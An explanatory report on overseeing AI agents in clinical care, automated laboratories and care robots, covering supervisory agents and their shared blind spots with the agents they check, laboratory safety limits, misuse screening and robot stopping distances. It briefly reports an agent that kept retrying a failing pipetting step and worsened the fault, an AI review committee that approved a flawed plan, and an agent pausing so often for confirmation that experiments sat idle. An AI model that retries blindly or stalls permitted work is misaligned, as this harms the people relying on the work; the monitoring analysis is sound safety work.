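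This saving carries a risk, because an error that looks ordinary may never reach the auditor. The action check would allow the spironolactone increase for the patient who nearly fainted, and the increase could get through both early stages too, because her symptom appears only in the conversation. If the early stages send the auditor 80% of dangerous cases and the auditor recognises 95% of those, the supervisor catches 76% overall. Sending the auditor a random sample of apparently normal cases as well would at least show how many dangerous cases the early stages miss.

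Euan Ashley, one of the project's leaders, told Vuong that several treatments may be right for a patient, so the team makes its task more manageable by looking for the smaller number of wrong ones. Akshay Chaudhari, another leader, said it is usually easier to be the critic than the artist. But Haider Warraich, ARPA-H's programme manager, told Fierce Healthcare that this programme's supervisory agent would be the harder part to build. Warraich is probably closer to the truth, because the supervisor must eventually work for any disease and with clinical agents its designers have never seen.

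### Two models with the same blind spot

A supervisor that resembles the clinical agent may approve the errors it is supposed to catch, as may a grader that runs on the agent's own foundation model. In the example above, 15 serious errors in 10,000 actions got past a supervisor that missed 5% of them. If one error in five came from a misunderstanding the two systems share, the supervisor would miss all of those and 5% of the rest, or 24% in total. Then 72 serious errors would reach patients instead of 15, though the supervisor's average score on a general test might hardly change.

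Some evidence suggests that the choice of checker matters. Yu (2026) found in *Trust as a Trajectory Property* that accuracy fell from 88% to 56% when language models criticised their own answers, and recovered to 90% when different models did the checking. The experiment did not involve a clinical agent treating patients or establish how different the two models have to be.

ARPA-H anticipated the objection and requires the two kinds of agent to remain technically independent. Its call describes separate development and training as essential to limit "AI sycophancy", in which one system goes along with the other. But ARPA-H bars teams from building a foundation model from scratch, so each must start from an existing one, and only a few companies make the strongest models. It also tells the teams to pool data and combine their agents into one product. OpenAI is a partner in Stanford's project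 and has joined UpDoc's, according to UpDoc (2026). Its involvement in both does not mean that the two systems will run on the same model, but a hospital ought to ask whether they do.

One response is to check the agent with different methods. STEWARD's first two stages use statistics and rules, which are unlikely to misread a sentence in the same way as a language model. The supervisor can also use independent data. If it takes the potassium result directly from the laboratory, it will not inherit a figure that the clinical agent copied wrongly. Neither approach covers subtle errors of clinical judgement, which only the auditing agent is likely to notice.

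Humans therefore still need to audit both the cases the supervisor approved and those it flagged. Evaluators should also measure how many known errors the supervisor catches, as they would for a model that grades test answers.

Stanford hopes the FDA will qualify STEWARD as a Medical Device Development Tool, which would make it easier for other developers to use. Wide use would spread the cost of a good supervisor, but any blind spot in STEWARD would then affect every hospital that relies on it.

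### When the supplier changes the foundation model

A clinical agent can change through STEWARD's feedback or through an update from the foundation model's supplier, and the agent's manufacturer may have no say in the update. The first defence is to fix the version, so that the agent keeps calling the same model until its manufacturer decides to switch. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the contract should also require them to give notice. Hall Render advises companies to review their terms on audit rights, incident response and contingency plans as well.

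An agent can change even when its version name stays the same. Moore (2026) points out in *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare* that customers of commercial agent platforms typically cannot fully inspect the system prompts or how requests are routed between models. Innolitics has proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. This is sensible and inexpensive, but an update on Monday morning could still affect patients that day before the test runs. Moore suggests using locally controlled models where transparency matters most. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model decides when to change it, but must also find and fix the model's faults itself.

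The FDA is considering a range of controls for changes, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect (Arnold & Porter). Predetermined change control plans fall in between, but they help little with a supplier's unforeseen updates.

The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file for foundation models. The supplier would give the agency confidential information about a model, which might include its architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and commitments to give notice of updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their applications with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the arrangement is similar to how a maker of gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without telling the drug companies that buy them.

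A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use or relieve the manufacturer of testing its own device. It would help FDA reviewers more than hospitals, which could not read it. Suppliers also have little reason to take part, as the FDA concedes, because medical devices are a small share of their business and disclosure carries risks. A published promise of 90 days' notice would probably help patients more than a confidential description of the architecture.

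### One update, from notice to restored service

In this hypothetical case, the heart-failure agent runs on a fixed version of another company's model. The model's supplier gives 30 days' notice that it will retire that version.

| Day | What happens | Who changes doses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer receives the notice and tells its hospitals | The agent, on the old version |
| 2–7 | It runs 1,200 benchmark cases on the new version | The agent, on the old version |
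| 8–15 | It corrects a fault and repeats the whole benchmark | The agent, on the old version |
| 16–37 | Two hospitals run the new version in shadow mode | The agent until day 30, then nurses |
| 38–58 | The new version treats patients | The agent proposes, and a nurse approves |
| 59 | The hospitals restore full service | The agent, on the new version |

The new version fails 12 cases that the old version passed, although its total is slightly lower, at 22 failures compared with 24. A manufacturer that compared only the totals would have released it. Nine of the 12 cases involve patients who take ibuprofen and mention it only if asked. The new version writes shorter messages and has stopped asking about painkillers. Ibuprofen can damage the kidneys and raise potassium, and the pharmacy record would not show it because patients buy it without a prescription.

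The manufacturer changes the harness so that the agent cannot raise a dose until the patient has answered a question about painkillers. It then repeats all 1,200 cases, because fixing one fault can cause another. It also retests the supervisory agent, which learned what was normal from the old version's messages and might now flag harmless changes of style or miss new kinds of error.

On day 30 the old version becomes unavailable while the new one is still in shadow mode. The agent's safe mode cannot depend on the old model, so patients receive a fixed questionnaire and nurses decide the doses. From day 38 a nurse must approve each dose change the agent proposes. After three weeks and about 300 dose increases without a serious error, the hospitals let the agent act alone again. They still require a nurse's approval for spironolactone, because this record is compatible with a serious-error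 rate of 1%.

Patients went 29 days without the full service, and 60 days' notice would have avoided the interruption. The timetable also depends on an approved change control plan that covers the update. If the plan did not cover it, the nurses would have to continue until the FDA had reviewed a new submission.

### Evidence before release or after it

The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly supports this. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can find failures that nobody predicted. Access to care is another argument for the change, since nearly half of American counties have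 no cardiologist and a long wait for evidence also harms patients.

The main objection to monitoring is that it usually finds harm after patients have suffered it. Monitoring also depends on people who may not do it well. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates on their own devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". A company with thousands of paying customers has less reason to look for faults than one still waiting for permission to sell.

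Lenz notes that when the FDA offered this trade before, the open questions were about a device's effectiveness. Uncertainty about effectiveness is easier to accept than uncertainty about safety. The FDA is already trying a version of the trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

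How much harm the trade risks depends on how many decisions the agent makes and how quickly somebody stops it:

serious errors before a halt = decisions per week × error rate × weeks until the halt

An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a week with a 1% serious-error rate will make 400 serious errors if it takes four weeks to halt. If the FDA had capped it at 200 decisions a week, it would make eight. The rising patient cap suggested earlier for licensed agents would therefore make this trade safer too.

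How quickly monitoring reveals an error matters just as much. A wrong spironolactone increase usually shows up in the next potassium test, so early release to a few hundred patients could be reasonable if the agent cannot continue treatment without that test. An agent that tells people whether a mole needs a doctor's attention might miss melanomas for a year before monitoring revealed it, so its developer should have to produce the evidence before release.

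## Agents that run laboratory experiments

The pumps, heaters and robot arms in a self-driving laboratory carry out an agent's commands automatically, whereas a pharmacist or patient may question what a clinical agent does. An error in the laboratory can injure staff, start a fire, or produce a false result that other scientists rely on.

A static model might predict which of 1,000 chemical mixtures is most promising, but a chemist then decides whether to make it. An agent can have the mixture made, measure it and choose the next one, perhaps overnight when the building is empty. It therefore needs limits on its physical actions, and somebody has to check the findings it reports.

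### From a goal to an instrument command

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers can run remotely through software. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the goal was to make a test protein as cheaply as possible. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture has many ingredients, including DNA, salts and sugars, and changing the amount of one can alter the best amount of another.

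The goal reached the instruments in five steps:

1. GPT-5 wrote a structured file describing the contents of a plate, a plastic tray with 384 small wells.
2. A validation program checked the file against the ingredients in stock, the permitted volumes and the required controls.
3. Ginkgo's software converted the file into commands for dispensers, incubators and measuring instruments.
4. Robot arms and a transport track moved the plate between the instruments, which ran the reactions and measured the protein.
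5. The software sent the measurements back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next batch.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six months. The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 calculated from the best earlier study.

Ginkgo's staff still did much of the work. They wrote every protocol that ran the instruments, and prepared, loaded and unloaded the reagents. They also reformulated solutions that the machines dispensed badly, bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. GPT-5 could choose what went into each well, but it could not invent a new way to use the equipment. Performance rose sharply just after the project added the improved DNA and extract, internet access and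 the paper describing the earlier record, so the results cannot show how much of the saving was due to GPT-5.

The researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed validation. Two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds had fundamental flaws despite passing validation. On one, GPT-5 had changed the volume of a required buffer, which overfilled the wells. On the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well. An error rate of 0.4% is excellent when the worst outcome is a wasted plate, but if the plates had been batches of explosive chemicals, each error might have caused an accident.

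### Five bodies, each with part of the job

Several bodies govern parts of a laboratory agent's work, and most of their rules predate agents. No single agency authorises laboratory agents the way the FDA authorises medical devices.

| Body | What it controls | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety regulator | Hazards to staff, often through the employer's written safety plan | The details of a particular experiment |
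| Biosafety committee | Research with engineered DNA or dangerous organisms | Hazardous chemistry, and variations introduced after approval |
| Funder | The conditions of its grants | Privately funded work |
| Instrument maker | Limits built into the machine | What is in the tube |
| Cloud laboratory | Which customers and experiments it accepts | What a customer does elsewhere with the results |

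In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to have a written plan for protecting their workers. The National Institutes of Health makes review by a biosafety committee a condition of its funding for research with engineered DNA. In Europe, instrument makers face the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

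The main difficulty is speed, because no committee could examine each of about 6,000 mixtures a month. A biosafety committee approves a project from the scientists' written description and trusts them to recognise when the work has moved beyond it. Somebody has to translate the approval into limits that software can enforce, and none of the five bodies clearly has that job.

### When a valid command is dangerous

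The two flawed plates passed because a validation program can only apply the rules it contains. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls the general problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". A command can be correctly written and within the range the instrument accepts but still cause a fire.

The framework's main example is a chemical reaction that gives off heat. An agent proposes adding all the catalyst at once to finish the reaction quickly. The command is valid because the pump can carry it out, but the reaction would then produce heat faster than the reactor can remove it. A simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300°C.

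The framework first defines the conditions in which the laboratory may operate. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers may specify that a car drives itself only on certain roads or in certain weather. A laboratory might require that the reactor stay below 80°C, that two incompatible chemicals never share a vessel, and that the robot arm keep clear of the stirrer. Each requirement is a mathematical function of the laboratory's current state, and the laboratory is within its operating conditions only when every requirement holds.

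Such a list protects against hazards that somebody foresaw and a sensor can detect. *Safe-SDL* mentions reported incidents in which reactions overheated, robots collided and systems misidentified materials. It attributes the incidents mostly to gaps in the list, missing sensors or weak checks of the agent's plan.

### Keeping a reactor below 80°C

If the heater switches off only when the reactor reaches a fixed limit of 80°C, the hot walls will keep warming the liquid past it. The framework therefore uses control barrier functions, which restrict how fast a system may approach a limit.

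Let *T* be the temperature and *h* = 80 − *T* the remaining margin in degrees. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

For the reactor, this means the temperature may rise by at most *γ*(80 − *T*) degrees a minute. If an engineer sets *γ* to 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by up to 5°C a minute at 30°C, 1°C at 70°C, and 0.1°C at 79°C, so its temperature can approach 80°C but not exceed it.

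The controller changes the agent's command as little as possible. If the agent commands heating at 3°C a minute, the controller allows that rate up to 50°C and then gradually reduces it. The reactor takes 30 minutes to go from 50°C to 78.5°C, whereas it would reach 80°C in ten minutes without the controller.

The guarantee depends on the controller being able to cool the vessel fast enough. Suppose the reaction warms the vessel by 4°C a minute and full cooling removes only 2°C a minute. The temperature then rises by at least 2°C a minute whatever the controller does. Above 60°C the rule requires a slower rise, so no available command satisfies it. Before the run starts, someone must therefore compare the greatest heat the reaction could produce with the cooling capacity. The guarantee also depends on the thermometer being accurate, because if it reads 5°C too low, the real limit is 85°C.

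### Committing to a command in stages

*Safe-SDL* also divides each operation into stages, much as a bank's database completes a transfer only if every part of it succeeds:

1. The agent requests a change, and the system logs the request with the agent's reasons.
2. The system reserves the equipment, so that no other program can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. A simulation runs the whole operation, because a reaction can start and end at a safe temperature and overheat in between.
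4. A separate program tests the simulated run against the operating conditions.
5. If it passes, the instruments carry out the command while sensors watch for departures from the prediction.
6. The system confirms that the result matches the plan and releases the equipment.

In the catalyst example, the command fails at the fourth stage. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this version passes.

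The comparison with a database holds only until the fifth stage, because an engineer cannot remove a partly added catalyst from a reaction the way a bank can reverse a partly completed transfer. Instead, the engineer has to define a safe way to stop each operation partway, such as closing the valve and leaving the cooling and stirrer on. Some processes leave no time for a safe stop. *Safe-SDL* describes a method that heats materials above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, far faster than a person can react. In such cases, safety depends on limiting the available energy and on passive devices such as relief valves.

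*Safe-SDL* reports no measurements of its own and leaves deployment results to later versions. It presents the catalyst case as a real intervention but does not report how many dangerous commands such checks stop or how many safe ones they block. The mathematics of control barrier functions is sound, but its guarantees apply to a model of the reactor. That model is least reliable for a new reaction, which is often the kind scientists most want an agent to explore.

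The framework would let a system gain autonomy after completing a number of operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. By the approximation used earlier for clinical agents, 300 incident-free operations are compatible with an incident rate of up to 1%. That rate may be acceptable for moving water between wells, but it is far too high for a reaction that could burst its vessel.

### A bounded agent on a real instrument

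A test at the University of Toronto provides better evidence. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and identifies them partly by mass. The agent had to find which of several oxidants, at four strengths each, produced the most of an orange dye. The 28 samples were in wells on one plate.

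A researcher approved the objective, the measurement method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells, and separately enabled the agent to act. The agent could then choose and submit measurements without asking each time. Software checked every request, and the agent could not command the instrument directly.

The software refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent to act. Later, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. It correctly noticed that two wells had probably received no usable sample, and its ranking of the oxidants matched a conventional analysis.

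In a separate simulation using the recorded data, the agent chose which wells to measure and found the best one at about the seventh injection. Finding it by measuring the 28 wells in random order would take 14.5 injections on average, about twice as many.

The most instructive failure was that the researcher bypassed the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new limit went directly into the database. Ten extra injections of a dye are harmless, but the same shortcut could raise a temperature limit. A laboratory needs an amendment procedure quick enough that people will use it even late in the day. The researchers also did not try the emergency stop, so the test provides no evidence that it works.

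### Genentech's foam

Even a permitted action can make a fault worse if the agent misunderstands it. Researchers at Genentech, a drug company, had Anthropic's model Claude run a standard protein measurement with a pipetting robot, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Protein solutions foam easily, and bubbles make both the volume drawn up and the final reading less accurate.

Claude took the resulting errors for software faults, Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*. It tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and produced more foam. The researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and tell Claude to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the project by the technology company noze. It had also recovered without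 help from other faults, such as failing to pick up a pipette tip.

In a laboratory, each attempt changes the sample, so retrying is riskier than in software, where a failed request usually leaves everything as it was. Here retrying spoiled a few wells, but an agent that responded to a blocked tube by pumping harder could burst it. A simple protection would be to allow one retry, then require a fresh sample or a person to step in.

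### What the Model Hardware Standard requires

The Genentech work was an early trial of the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic released as a research preview in August 2026. The standard concerns drivers, the programs that translate between a computer and a device. A compliant driver has to:

- offer simple commands to read a value, such as the temperature, and to write one;
- make the device discoverable in a common format, so that agents and other devices can find it;
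- produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

The third requirement matters most for safety. Information such as the weight of a robotic arm has often existed only in a paper manual or a technician's memory. The device's owner now describes it in ordinary language, or answers an agent's questions about it, and the driver generates the file. This makes limits, such as the speed and angles of a robot arm, easy to add, but an omission or misunderstanding in the description could end up in the file. A technician should therefore test each limit on the device before an agent uses it.

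Enforced limits are especially important because an agent can combine commands into a script that the devices run without the agent. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, Claude wrote a script that restores a laser to its exact frequency. The script succeeded in 695 of 700 trials (99%), compared with 58% for an earlier script written by people. A fixed script is easier to inspect than an agent, but it cannot respond to a fault that its author did not expect.

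In the most direct safety test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created six faults, including a missing plate, a plate turned the wrong way and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but six is a small number. Even if the faults had been a random sample of possible faults, a system that misses more than a third of them could plausibly have blocked all six.

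When noze checked at the end of August, the standard had no public text, no published test of whether a driver complies, and no written security model. Anthropic plans to make it open source after the preview and is developing further safety evaluations with its partners. Until buyers can test for compliance, a claim that an instrument supports the standard is little evidence of how well its limits work.

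### How well models recognise laboratory hazards

External limits would matter less if agents reliably recognised danger. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using 164 tasks photographed by a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The tasks range from harmless operations to ones a robot should refuse. The model has to spot the unsafe features, explain the danger and plan what to do.

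In a benchmark from March 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 92.0% for people. On the open-ended tasks, it scored 53.7 and people scored 87.3. Recognising the right answer in a list is evidently much easier than noticing an unlabelled bottle that nobody has mentioned. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap between the two formats is still a reason to distrust a safety score based on multiple choice.

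A newer model was still unreliable at a different safety task in November. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ChemTriage*, asked models to review synthesis plans before an automated laboratory ran them. They took 34 published procedures and wrote three versions of the laboratory's records for each. In one procedure, a pump adds 120.5 mL of a reagent:

| What the laboratory's record states | What the pump would deliver | Correct decision |
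|---|---|---|
| Concentration of 0.48 mol/L | 0.058 mol, the planned amount | Approve |
| No concentration | Unknown | Ask a person |
| Concentration of 0.20 mol/L | 0.024 mol, 42% of the plan | Reject |

GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, averaged 59.4% across the three kinds of case, compared with the third that random guessing would get right. It often asked for help, but almost as often when the records were complete as when something was missing. The researchers' own method, which makes the model link every requirement to a specific record and adds a second review where needed, reached 70.8% on the same cases.

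A committee of specialist AI reviewers did worst. It averaged 45.9%, compared with 73.1% for the researchers' method on the cases that both completed. This was partly due to the ordinary program that combined the specialists' opinions. The program discarded any warning that did not cite a record in the required way, and it approved the plan if no warnings were left. In one case, this turned a rejection into an approval. A safety check should instead stop the run when it cannot interpret a warning.

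The models were good at arithmetic, with 94% to 98% accuracy on questions about a single quantity in isolation. They had difficulty judging which facts mattered to the whole procedure. A laboratory can therefore use such a reviewer to find problems that people overlook, but its approval should not replace a fixed limit or a chemist's review of a hazardous plan.

### Deliberate misuse

Operating limits do little to stop someone who wants to make something harmful, because dangerous substances can often be made at safe temperatures. OpenAI acknowledges that its protein work may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under an internal framework.

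Laboratories cannot rely on the foundation model to refuse harmful requests. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found that a foundation model's safety does not reliably carry over to the science agent built on it. *Safe-SDL* therefore proposes adding lists of permitted materials, enforced by software that people cannot bypass by manipulating the model.

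User vetting establishes who is making a request and why. A cloud laboratory can verify a customer's identity and institution, and ask for evidence that a biosafety committee has approved the project. The signed attestations described earlier for prescriptions could provide that evidence. Vetting works less well against an insider or a stolen account, and strict requirements could exclude legitimate scientists who work outside large institutions.

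Many companies that make DNA screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking the customer. This is a useful control because an agent cannot make a physical object out of text alone. But screening covers only orders placed with companies that screen, and a sequence that doesn't resemble any in the comparison set is harder to judge.

Screening requests and identifying who placed them are more effective together. Suppose a cloud laboratory receives 100,000 requests a year, two of them malicious, and its screening flags 90% of malicious requests and 1% of innocent ones. It will flag about 1,000 requests, of which perhaps two are malicious. Reviewers can clear most of the others quickly if they know who placed each request and which approved project it belongs to. Without that information, they are likely to start approving everything.

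Agents that can act also need different rules from agents that only give advice. A person who receives advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may fail to get them or attract attention while trying. An agent connected to a supplier and a laboratory can provide all three. But its actions can also be controlled in ways that advice can't, such as through accounts, orders and locks on instruments.

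A vaccine researcher may have good reason to ask an agent how a pathogen infects cells, but a rule strict enough for an unattended laboratory would block the answer. It makes more sense to allow much ordinary scientific discussion, and to require a verified user, an approved project and sometimes a second person's consent before the agent orders materials or starts an experiment. Some advice would still be unsafe, because someone can take detailed instructions to a laboratory that has no controls. The most dangerous information therefore needs protection even when the agent controls no laboratory equipment.

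### Safeguards before autonomy

People disagree about how much freedom an agent should have within these rules. In *Risks of AI Scientists* (2025), Tang, Jin and colleagues argue that safeguards should take priority over autonomy, because a scientific agent may act in a field where even experts cannot predict every consequence. They call for regulation of users, alignment of agents, and attention to how the environment responds to the agents' actions.

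The opposing view is that people should set the goal and then let the agent execute freely, because frequent interruptions take away much of a self-driving laboratory's speed. At QuEra, Claude often stopped for confirmation before steps it considered slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. A scientist woken repeatedly for harmless questions may also start approving requests without reading them. QuEra's team still preferred an agent that was too cautious to one that was not cautious enough.

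The argument for free execution is weak if a goal is the only limit on the agent. For example, "Make this protein as cheaply as possible" does not rule out a toxic ingredient or an overheated reactor. Liu and colleagues offer a better version, in which the researcher approves both the goal and the permitted actions. The agent then needs no further consent as long as it keeps to those actions. This gives the agent considerable freedom and is compatible with putting safeguards first.

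The remaining disagreement is over how wide those limits should be at the start. An agent could reasonably begin with wide limits and learn by trial and error when it is adjusting a laser and can reverse each change in seconds. A chemist should approve each increase in the scale of a reaction whose heat output nobody has measured, even if waiting for approval leaves the equipment idle overnight.

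### The A-Lab dispute

An agent can work safely and still report something false. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine learning interpreted X-ray measurements to identify what had formed.

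Leeman and colleagues examined A-Lab's products in *PRX Energy* in 2024 and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Their two main criticisms were that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions assumed each element occupies its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share positions at random, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials of this disordered kind.

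The A-Lab team defended the work as a demonstration of autonomous synthesis, but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data more carefully. The robots made dozens of materials with little help, which was the engineering aim. But the team also claimed in its paper that the materials were new, and the critics' objections to that claim are serious.

A-Lab predates today's agents, but the same problem can arise whenever one system both makes a sample and identifies it. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that yielded both the intended product and a by-product of identical mass. The instrument measured only mass, so the system treated the synthesis as successful, continued to the next steps and ended with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a measurement that does not depend on mass.

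The Toronto researchers checked their dye more carefully. Three chemists independently reviewed the agent's identification, and the team then made the dye by a published method and confirmed that it gave the same signals. The dye's identity is therefore well established, but the ranking of the reactions is less certain because each condition was tried in only one well.

### Luck among 36,000 mixtures

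Running many experiments also creates a statistical problem. Suppose 30,000 mixtures were all equally good, and each was measured four times, with a random error of 8.5% in the average. The best-looking mixture would still appear about 35% better than the typical mixture by chance. An agent that always reports its best result will therefore tend to overstate the improvement.

The solution is to repeat the most promising experiments and use only the new measurements. Smith and colleagues retested leading mixtures in larger tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. The comparison is imperfect because they took the cost of the earlier record from the published study instead of running that mixture alongside their own. They also tried one of their mixtures on 12 other proteins, and it produced only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard test. Repeating the tests in a second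 laboratory, with its own reagents and instruments, would be a stronger check.

### Records, and who signs for a finding

King lists the automation of error among the dangers of AI scientists and calls for complete provenance, a record of where each result came from. Besides the log of actions that a clinical agent needs, the record of a scientific finding has to include:

- the raw instrument files, as well as the agent's interpretation of them;
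- every experiment, including failures and those the agent abandoned;
- changes that people made to the materials, methods or limits.

Without a record of the failures, a reader who sees one success cannot tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 36,000. The Toronto system stores most of this information, which a laboratory can also use to test a new version of an agent on old data.

GPT-5 also wrote useful laboratory notebook entries. In early entries, it flagged differences of more than 40% between supposedly identical wells. Ginkgo's staff then changed the solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. But if the notebook differs from the dispenser's log, an investigator should start with the log.

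Someone must take responsibility for an experiment's findings, and journals generally require human authors who can answer for the work. *Safe-SDL* makes scientists responsible for research intent, engineers and compliance officers for safety limits, and suppliers for the reliability of their hardware. That division is sensible for accidents, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for whether the conclusion is true.

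The scientist who leads the project is the natural choice to sign, although nobody can personally check 36,000 wells. They can inspect the raw data behind the main claim, have somebody repeat the experiment without the agent, and examine a random sample of the other records. If 5% of the records contain a serious flaw, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. A scientist who has no time for these checks should not sign, even if the agent has already written the paper.

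## Robots directed by language models

A care robot has to work within reach of the people it helps, whereas a laboratory can keep people away from its robots while they run. A static model in a care home might predict which residents are likely to fall, but a robot directed by a language model can physically injure a resident, for example by knocking them over while bringing them a walking frame.

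Older industrial robots mostly repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, often behind a fence. A language-model robot takes instructions in ordinary language, plans the steps and moves through rooms its makers have never seen. Its safety depends both on how it moves and on whether it accepts only the instructions it should. Engineers have detailed standards and decades of practice for making robots move safely, but only some benchmarks and very few rules for deciding which instructions a robot should accept.

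### From a request to a movement

Suppose that a care-home resident asks a robot for a glass of water. Three layers turn the request into movement:

1. **The planner** is a language model that also takes in images, video and sound. It works out the steps, talks to people and checks progress. Here it might call a navigation tool, ask the next layer to pick up a glass, and look at the video to see whether the glass is in the robot's hand.
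2. **The action model** turns camera images and a short instruction, such as "pick up the glass", into commands for the joints. Engineers call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA.
3. **The controller** drives the motors and keeps speed and force within set limits. Safety-rated sensors and circuits can stop the robot whatever the other two layers command.

Google DeepMind sells or lends the first two layers to companies that build robots. Its current planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2, released on 30 July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the planner can direct any action model or robot interface that a developer declares as a tool, so the planner is the agent and uses the rest of the robot as equipment. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest action model on 10 November.

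The layers fail in different ways. The planner might bring plain water to a resident who can only swallow thickened drinks. The action model might sweep a vase off the counter while reaching for the glass, and the controller might brake too late. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) collects scores from Google DeepMind's charts that help separate the planner's failures from the action model's. The planner scored 60.0% when it directed an action model on a real robot, and 74.0% when it directed a person who operated the robot remotely. The person presumably recovered from bad grasps and vague instructions, but the planner still fell about a quarter short of a full score.

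### Stopping in front of a resident

A wheeled robot now carries the glass towards the resident, who is sitting in an armchair. The figures here are invented but plausible. The robot's safety scanner reacts to anything within 0.4 m, and the robot must stop 0.1 m short of it, which leaves 0.3 m for stopping. The robot keeps its speed for the 0.2 seconds that the scanner and controller take to react, and then the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second.

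If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.10 m before the brakes act and 0.125 m while braking, or about 0.23 m in all. Setting *d* to 0.3 m and solving for *v* gives a speed limit of 0.6 m/s, a slow walk.

The result is very different if the planner has to detect the resident's movement and order the stop. According to Utomo, the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image a second. If the resident leans forward just after one image, the planner may not receive the next for a full second. If it then takes half a second to respond, the total reaction time is 1.5 seconds.

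| Speed | Stopping distance, controller reacts in 0.2 s | Stopping distance, planner reacts in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.32 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.23 m | 0.88 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.70 m | 2.00 m |

If the planner must stop the robot, the speed limit falls from 0.6 to 0.19 m/s. Better brakes would hardly help, because the robot covers nearly all of its stopping distance before it begins to brake.

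The scanner's reaction distance also has to allow for the resident's movement. At 0.6 m/s the robot needs 0.8 seconds to stop, and a resident who gets up and steps toward it at 1 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time. The scanner would have to react at 1.2 m instead of 0.4 m. A sensible design slows the robot at 1.2 m and lets it continue slowly from there. Once it holds out the glass, the robot is too close for distance to protect the resident, so the controller has to limit the force of any contact.

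The load can also lengthen the stopping distance. If the robot can brake only half as hard without tipping over or spilling the water, it needs 0.48 m to stop from 0.6 m/s, which is more than the distance available. The engineer should therefore calculate the limit for the heaviest load the robot will carry and the most slippery floor it will cross.

### Why the stop does not depend on the model

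Machine-safety engineers keep the last layer independent of the others mainly because they have to show how rarely it fails. The standards IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 grade safety functions by reliability. Performance level d, the ISO 13849-1 grade that industrial robots commonly need, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. An engineer can show that a scanner that shuts off the drive whenever something enters a zone meets this limit, because the function is simple and the failure rates of its parts are known.

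Nobody can yet do this for a language model. On Google DeepMind's test of whether a model recognises that a person is within a metre, ER 2 scored 93.0%. If only one in ten of its wrong answers was a missed person, and the robot met one person an hour, it would miss seven people in every 1,000 hours. A real robot takes many images of each person, so the true figure should be lower, but a model tends to repeat the same mistake on consecutive images of the same dark corridor.

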